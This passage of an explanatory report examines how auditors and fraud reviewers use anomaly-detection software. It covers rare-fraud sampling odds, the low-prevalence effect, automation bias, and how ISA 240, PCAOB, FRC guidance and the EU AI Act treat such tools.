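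Svanberg and colleagues argue that the usual design, in which a record either breaks a rule or does not, makes it hard to control the number of exceptions. If auditors raise a limit from $50,000 to $75,000 to get fewer exceptions, they must run the rules again to find out how many remain, and several rules can interact. The researchers instead trained a supervised classifier that gives each record a probability of error, so auditors can adjust a single threshold until the list contains only as many records as they have time to review.

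Researchers tried this at the agency that runs pensions for Swedish government employees. Employers sometimes fail to report that someone has left a job, and the mistake can stay in the register for years. The data covered 131,039 people, with more than 130 features. For 6,538 of them, about 5%, somebody had later corrected an end date, and the researchers used these corrections as labels. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

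| Threshold | Records to read | Errors found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 17,600 | about 4,600 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.2 | about 9,300 | about 3,300 | 36% | 51% |
| 0.3 | about 3,600 | about 1,900 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.4 | about 2,300 | about 1,500 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1,612 | 1,177 | 73% | 18% |

The list at the highest threshold is worth reviewing because almost three in four entries on it are real errors, although it leaves out 82% of the known errors. At one point the paper describes this as identifying 73% of errors, but 73% is the precision.

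Moving the threshold changes how far down the ranking the auditors read, but it does not raise the rank of an error that the model placed near the bottom. The labels are also selective, so some of the false alarms may be real errors, and the recall covers only mistakes of kinds that people had already noticed. The researchers also treated all the records as if they came from one unchanging process, so the test does not show how the ranking's accuracy would change over time.

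The pension errors were more common than fraud usually is. Svanberg and colleagues recommend having at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against using the method when the rate is below 0.5%. By that advice, an auditor looking for 20 frauds in a ledger should not rely on the method. They also reject random sampling as a way to set priorities, because a random sample contains no larger share of errors than the whole population. That reasoning holds if the aim is to find as many errors as possible, but a random sample can also show what the ranking misses.

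### What random review can and cannot find

Randomly reviewing cases that a system passed works well for finding common mistakes. If the system is wrong about 5% of these cases, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one mistake.

Rare fraud is much harder to catch this way. Suppose F of N entries are fraudulent, and a person reviews n at random. Each fraud escapes selection with probability 1 − n/N, so approximately:

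chance of including at least one fraud = 1 − (1 − n/N)^F

If 20 of 100,000 entries are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of including at least one fraud. The auditor would have to review about 13,900 entries to raise that chance to 95%. Reviewers may also miss frauds in the entries they check. If they recognise half of the frauds they see, the chance of finding at least one with 100 reviews falls to about 1%.

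Finding no fraud in 100 random reviews proves little, since that result is compatible with a fraud rate of up to 3%, or 3,000 frauds in this ledger. The chance of including a fraud grows as reviews accumulate. If each month brought 100,000 new entries, 20 of them fraudulent, 100 random reviews a month would have a 21% chance of including at least one fraud over a year.

Auditors can improve these odds with stratified sampling, which means dividing the entries into groups by risk and reviewing more from the riskier ones. Suppose they consider 5,000 of the 100,000 entries risky, perhaps because somebody posted them by hand. The table shows the chance that 100 reviews include at least one of the 20 frauds.

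| Frauds among the 5,000 risky entries | All 100 reviews in the risky group | 80 in the risky group, 20 elsewhere | 100 from the whole ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 2% |
| 16 | 28% | 23% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 2% |

The division helps only if fraud is more common in the risky group than elsewhere. If just one of the group's 5,000 entries is fraudulent, its fraud rate matches that of the whole ledger, and the auditors gain nothing. They would do better to ignore their theory of where fraud occurs if the group contains no fraud at all. They usually cannot check the theory in advance, because their past findings come mostly from where they looked. Keeping some reviews outside the risky group loses a few points when the theory is right, but leaves a small chance of discovering that it is wrong.

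### Dividing 100 reviews

Suppose an auditor can review 100 of the 100,000 entries. The 50 entries the detector ranks highest contain 24 real irregularities, and the next 50 contain 16. She reviews the first 50, then divides her remaining 50 reviews among three purposes instead of continuing down the ranking. All the numbers are invented, and the split is an example that hasn't been shown to be the best one.

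| Purpose | Reviews | Hits if used for the ranking | Hits in this split | Cost in hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Five from each of five anomaly types | 25 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| High-value or unfamiliar entries | 15 | 4.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Random entries that the system passed | 10 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Because of the split, she misses ten hits, a quarter of the total. Most of what she finds still comes from the 50 highest-scoring cases, but these reveal only irregularities that the system can already detect, possibly all of one type. If she reviewed only those cases, her feedback could narrow the system's search further.

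The minimum for each anomaly type guards against this. She needs a separate list for each type, such as new accounts or unusual pairs of accounts, because the overall ranking may put all examples of one type far down. She could divide her 25 reviews unequally among the five types, giving more to those that matter most for the particular company. The measure that Gronewald and colleagues use to score detectors lets an auditor weight the types in the same way. These minimums don't help with types that nobody has thought of.

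For the third part, she could take the eight largest entries that the detector passed and the seven that differ most from its training data. Reviewing the large entries limits the damage from a wrong score. Catching one false payment of €400,000 matters far more than catching ten false expense claims of €200 each. The unfamiliar entries show where the detector has no basis for its scores, but most will be legitimate, and a single change in the business can produce thousands of them. After a reorganisation of the accounts, for example, seven postings to the same new account would teach her little more than one would, so it is better to group the unfamiliar entries first and take one from each group.

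The ten random entries reviewed each month are the hardest to justify by their results. With 20 frauds in the ledger, they have a 0.2% chance of including one, which rises to only 2.4% over a year of similar months. But they can expose a gross failure in the detector. If it had started to pass an error that affects 20% of entries, ten reviews would have an 89% chance of including an example.

A bank that faces thousands of similar card frauds might reasonably give nearly all its reviews to the highest-scoring cases, because each fraud caught prevents a loss of about the same size. An auditor who fears one large false entry would move reviews from the highest-scoring entries to high-value ones. Either could test different ways of dividing the reviews on past cases, with one known type of fraud removed from the detector's training data, and count both the frauds found and their total value.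 The test would still somewhat favour reviewing the highest scores, because an organisation mostly knows about frauds that its old methods could find.

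## How well do people handle rare exceptions, and what do the rules require?

People's accuracy in reviewing unusual cases depends partly on how often they see fraud and on what the software has already shown them. Few experiments have tested auditors or fraud analysts on rare fraud, so much of the evidence comes from other work, especially reading medical images.

### Why reviewers miss rare targets

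People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms as a single batch, in which half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

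Some of this is reasonable. Weak evidence of fraud deserves more attention in a queue where half of the cases are fraudulent than in one where almost none are. If p is the share of reviewed cases that are fraudulent, L the loss from a missed fraud and H the harm of a false accusation, a reviewer should call a case fraud when:

P(evidence | fraud) / P(evidence | honest) > (1 − p)/p × H/L

If both errors cost the same, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely under fraud as under no fraud when the probability of fraud, p, is 1%. When p is 50%, it only has to be more likely under fraud. The same is true at 1% if a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false accusation. A reviewer who becomes stricter just because fraud is rare will therefore dismiss cases worth pursuing. In the search experiments, people also stopped looking sooner when targets were rare, without any calculation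 of costs to justify it.

The effect should be weaker in an alert queue, because fraud is more common there than among all transactions. In the earlier bank example, 8.3% of alerts were fraud, compared with 0.1% of transactions. The effect is probably worst in random reviews of cases that the system passed. If 20 of 100,000 entries are fraudulent, an auditor who reads 100 random entries a month will see a fraudulent one about once every four years.

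Reading a ledger differs from searching a picture because an auditor can stop and look up a contract. Sorting email is somewhat closer to reading a ledger, and *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found that people detected a smaller share of malicious messages when such messages were rarer.

### When people follow the software and when they ignore it

A reviewer usually sees the system's opinion along with the case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A low fraud score could similarly mislead someone reviewing an unfamiliar fraudulent payment, and experience may protect the reviewer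 only partly.

Auditors have also shown the opposite tendency. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors gave less weight to evidence against management's figures when it came from an AI system instead of a human specialist. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants, 170 auditors at the four largest firms with an average of about four years of experience, played the auditor of a fictional bank that had estimated its loan losses.

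According to the audit firm's analysis, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The researchers told some auditors that the analysis came from human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system, and described its accuracy to both groups in the same words. They also varied how the bank's managers had valued the property behind the loans. Each auditor then proposed a correction to the accounts. The table shows the average correction in millions of dollars.

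| How management valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform method based on market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Judgement of loan officers and analysts | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When management had a uniform method, auditors given evidence from an AI system proposed a correction 43% smaller than auditors given the same evidence from human specialists. When management had relied on judgement, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Both groups agreed that their firm viewed the source as credible, with averages of 5.61 for the AI system and 5.92 for the specialists on a seven-point scale, so the smaller corrections are unlikely to come from a belief that the firm had not endorsed the AI system.

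The result is less firm than it looks in the table. The researchers dropped 29 of 199 participants who answered questions about the case incorrectly. With them included, the effect of management's method on the AI system's disadvantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and auditors who use it every day may behave differently. Judging an estimate of loan losses is also a different task from investigating a fraud alert.

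Still, this situation is common in fraud cases. The software flags an unusual entry, and a manager provides an orderly explanation with supporting documents. Wirecard's managers also offered explanations, and its auditors accepted several. The radiologists and the auditors may have made a similar mistake by settling for the answer that was easiest to defend.

In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford ran two experiments on how reliance on an algorithm depends jointly on the uncertainty of the estimate and whether the algorithm can adapt. According to Gies College of Business (2025), where Ulla teaches, the way a firm describes this adaptability influences how far people rely on the system. A firm could therefore change its auditors' reliance without making the tool more accurate. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to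 Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors probably use whether a specialist is human as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence.

One common proposal is to explain each score. Andrea Rozario, an accounting researcher interviewed in Gies College of Business' *Auditors leveraging AI in productivity and fraud detection still need human validation* (2025), suggests Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. She adds that these values show correlations and that a person still has to find out whether the fraud is real. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe and colleagues tested such explanations with professional fraud analysts and found no evidence that the explanations improved decisions. Explanations are also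 limited for unfamiliar payments, because the score they explain may be little more than a guess.

### False alerts, short deadlines and lost practice

In a 1995 laboratory study, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms tend to be true. Fraud analysts should do better, because they can read an alert before deciding how much effort to give it. But if the staff in the bank example took only 8.3% of alerts seriously, and chose them without regard to content, they would properly examine about 74 of the 900 frauds in the queue.

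Supervisors can make auditors less willing to pursue rare exceptions. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* that audit supervisors gave staff lower ratings when a justified investigation turned up no misstatement. If 92 of every 100 alerts are false, an auditor who pursues them all will look wasteful 92 times and will soon learn to close the odd ones quickly.

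Time limits determine what evidence a reviewer can get. If ten analysts each work seven hours and have to clear 1,000 alerts between them, they have 4.2 minutes per alert. In that time a reviewer can read the record, which the model has already scored, but can't get an answer from a bank. Time limits hurt reviews of unfamiliar cases most, because the reviewer has no similar case to compare them with and needs to ask somebody.

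A useful tool may also lead auditors to work less. Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025), in *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process*, study this with a game-theory model in which a manager chooses whether to commit fraud and an auditor chooses her effort after seeing an AI system's verdict on the company's controls. Let q be the probability of fraud given that verdict, and a the auditor's effort. A fraud escapes her with probability e^(−ba), where b measures how effective her effort is. An undetected fraud costs her D, and each unit of effort costs c. She chooses a to minimise:

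q × e^(−ba) × D + c × a

The minimum is where one more unit of effort would save as much as it costs, which gives:

q × e^(−ba) = c / (bD)

The left side is the probability that a fraud exists and escapes. The right side contains nothing about the AI system, so the tool cannot change this probability. Suppose c/(bD) is 1%. Without the tool, 4% of managers might commit fraud and a quarter of them escape. With it, 2% might commit fraud and half of them escape. The tool deters fraud, but each fraud that still happens is less likely to come to light. (The abstract describes the chance of detecting an actual fraud as unchanged, which conflicts with the paper's own analysis.)

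This preliminary model has no data behind it and assumes that both sides know how accurate the tool is, which nobody knows for a new kind of fraud. If the auditor wrongly believes that the tool covers the new kind, she cuts her effort and the tool doesn't make up for it.

Reviewers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after AI assistance was introduced. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. In auditing, the worry is that some people will never acquire the skills. Rozario points out that auditors learn by apprenticeship, and doubts that graduates can supervise work they have never done.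 This is an expert's opinion, and it will take years to test.

### What helps a reviewer

An organisation can plant invented frauds among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If the auditor with 100 random entries a month also gets five planted ones, about one entry in 21 that she reads will be fraudulent, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback.

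Planted cases also measure how well a reviewer detects fraud. If she catches 70 of 100, her recall on similar cases is probably between 60% and 78%. But whoever invents the cases will tend to copy frauds they already know, and she may learn to spot the inventor's habits. Some of the planted cases should therefore come from someone outside the team.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Radiologists who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI system, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgement first is therefore a good idea only where the software is unreliable. A bank could require it for unfamiliar payments and show the score immediately for routine ones. DWP goes further and never shows its staff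 the score.

The evidence for giving reviewers more authority comes from scandals, because few experiments have tested it. Some of the staff who decided fraud cases in Michigan followed the same fixed decision trees as the program, so putting a person in charge of those cases added little. Wirecard's auditors noticed oddities and took many of their questions to management. A reviewer who can hold a payment, or refuse to accept a balance until the bank has replied to her directly, can obtain information that the model never had. Holds also delay legitimate payments, so the organisation needs to limit how long a hold can last.

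### The international standard on fraud in audits

International Standard on Auditing 240 covers the auditor's responsibilities for fraud. The IAASB has revised it for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to Accounting Academy's *IAASB Issues Revised ISA 240 on Auditor Fraud Responsibilities* (2025), so the revision will first apply to most companies in the audit of their 2027 accounts. It covers audits of organisations of every size. It also adds reporting requirements on fraud for listed companies, according to IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025).

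Under the standard, auditors must treat management override as a significant risk in every audit, however honest the managers seem. They must ask the people who prepare the accounts about unusual activity and obtain evidence that they have the complete set of journal entries. They must test entries made at the end of the period and decide whether to test others from the rest of the year. They must also make some of their procedures unpredictable. The Australian version, from the standard-setter AUASB, has explanatory material on using automated tools to test journal entries.

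Some of these requirements help with unfamiliar fraud. Auditors have to test year-end entries even if no model flags any, and a manager who knows how the software works can't be sure what else the auditor will check. But the standard does not require anyone to find out what share of fraudulent entries a tool would catch, so an auditor could comply in full while using software that misses every cross-linked clearing.

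### US rules on technology-assisted analysis

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, has changed its standards to deal with software that analyses company data. The changes apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so many auditors are applying them for the first time this year.

The PCAOB explains that when auditors use software to pick out transactions for investigation, they should determine whether those items, alone or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls. This discourages auditors from dismissing a long list of exceptions one by one without asking what they have in common. But it covers only the items the software picked, and a new kind of fraud may be among the transactions it left out.

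Another change, which may have a wider effect, requires auditors who use one procedure for several purposes to achieve each of them. Suppose an auditor scores every entry in a ledger to find the risky ones and also wants to treat low scores as evidence that the remaining entries are sound. Finding many real irregularities among the high-scoring entries would serve the first purpose, but for the second she would need some idea of how many irregularities are among the low-scoring ones.

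The changes also require auditors to evaluate whether information is reliable when a company received it from outsiders and passed it to them electronically, as with a bank statement. This is close to the problem at Wirecard. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, told the regulator in a July 2025 letter that its members had unanswered questions about this requirement and that some were worried about complying with it (CAQ 2025). The PCAOB issued a policy statement on implementing the requirement that year.

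None of this requires anyone to measure the software itself. PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) expressly exclude AI-specific matters and how audit firms should evaluate their tools under their own quality control.

### What the UK regulator found and advises

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) questioned the six largest audit firms in 2024 about how they evaluate automated tools. All six tested that a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for instance by comparing its output with the expected output. None formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes.

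Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in its approval documents, although others said they covered limitations in training. Some firms tried new tools on lower-risk audits first. This is prudent, but those audits probably contain even less fraud than usual, so a trial without problems is weak evidence that the tool can detect fraud. The firms acknowledged that their approval processes might not cover the risks of AI and were planning changes, so their practices may have improved since 2024.

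On the same day as the review, the FRC published *AI in audit* (2025), which includes an invented example of an AI tool that looks for unusual journal entries. The tool may fail to flag postings to unusual accounts if the company makes them consistently, so the fictional firm adds a rule that flags account combinations its specialists consider odd.

The example also shows auditors using false positives well. The tool flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, and realise that the entries the tool passed under the same description may be the strange ones. They check those and find genuine transactions with the wrong description. If they had closed the alerts without checking further, they would not have learned that the tool's baseline for normal amounts was wrong.

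In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers systems that write text (generative AI) or carry out multi-step tasks (agentic AI). The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), calls it the first guidance on these systems from any audit regulator. The guidance comes closer than the other audit rules to asking for tests on unfamiliar cases. It suggests that firms test a tool on edge cases and diverse cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque system will fail. It also recommends monitoring for patterns of failure, and suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view to compare with the tool's output.

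But testing "may include" these cases, and the firm decides how much testing to do. The 2025 publications are not binding either. An audit firm could ignore this sensible advice and test its tool only on typical ledgers without breaking a rule in any of these documents.

The guidance also warns that auditors may misuse a correct output. A practitioner interviewed in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* considers this risk particularly tricky. With anomaly detectors, the obvious misuse is to treat unflagged entries as if somebody had checked them.

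### Fraud detection under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, but it treats fraud detection by banks and by benefit agencies differently. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's card-fraud model is therefore not subject to the high-risk duties, even if it regularly blocks honest customers with unusual habits. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and that entry has no exception for fraud detection.

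A benefit agency usually can't exempt a model that scores claimants from their personal data by arguing that it only selects claims for staff to check. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile people, as such a model usually does. The Dutch childcare-benefit model would probably count as high-risk today. Robodebt might not, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights.

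Developers of a high-risk system must test it against measures chosen in advance. They must tell users how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The agency that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it. Developers must design the system so that those staff can override it and remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

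The duty to report performance by group is closer to a required measurement on rare cases than anything in the auditing standards. It could have exposed a problem like the one DWP found among its oldest claimants. But it only helps if someone thinks to measure the right group. A developer who reports accuracy by age and sex may never check it for people with irregular pay. Reporting by group also misses new fraud schemes, because a scheme is not a group of people.

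These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Should the rules require a test on rare cases?

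All these rules keep a person involved in some way, but none clearly requires anyone to measure how well the software and its reviewers handle unfamiliar fraud. There are decent arguments for leaving it that way. Audit tools range from a query that one team writes for one client to software that a firm uses worldwide, and a test designed for the worldwide software would make no sense for the single query. Known frauds are also scarce, so if regulators set a pass mark, firms could meet it with planted anomalies that are easy to find, such as the new accounts that filled the top of the list in Gronewald's study.

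The FRC argues that an audit has to reduce the overall risk of a wrong opinion, and that a tool that sometimes errs may still reduce that risk more than the procedure it replaces. A rule that required judging the tool in isolation could push auditors back to reading small samples, which hardly ever contain a rare fraud.

This argument is sound only if somebody compares the two procedures. In 2024, none of the six largest firms was formally measuring how its tools affected audit quality. Smaller firms have less money and data for such work, so they are unlikely to do it voluntarily either.

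Regulators could require firms to test their tools without setting a pass mark. A firm would plant several types of irregularity in real ledgers, including at least one that the tool's developers had not prepared for. It would then record how many of each type the tool flagged and how many of those the reviewers recognised. The firm would choose types that suit its clients and show the results to its inspectors. Firms that buy their tools would need the supplier's help, because they often cannot find out what data the developers used and so cannot tell which types are new to the tool.
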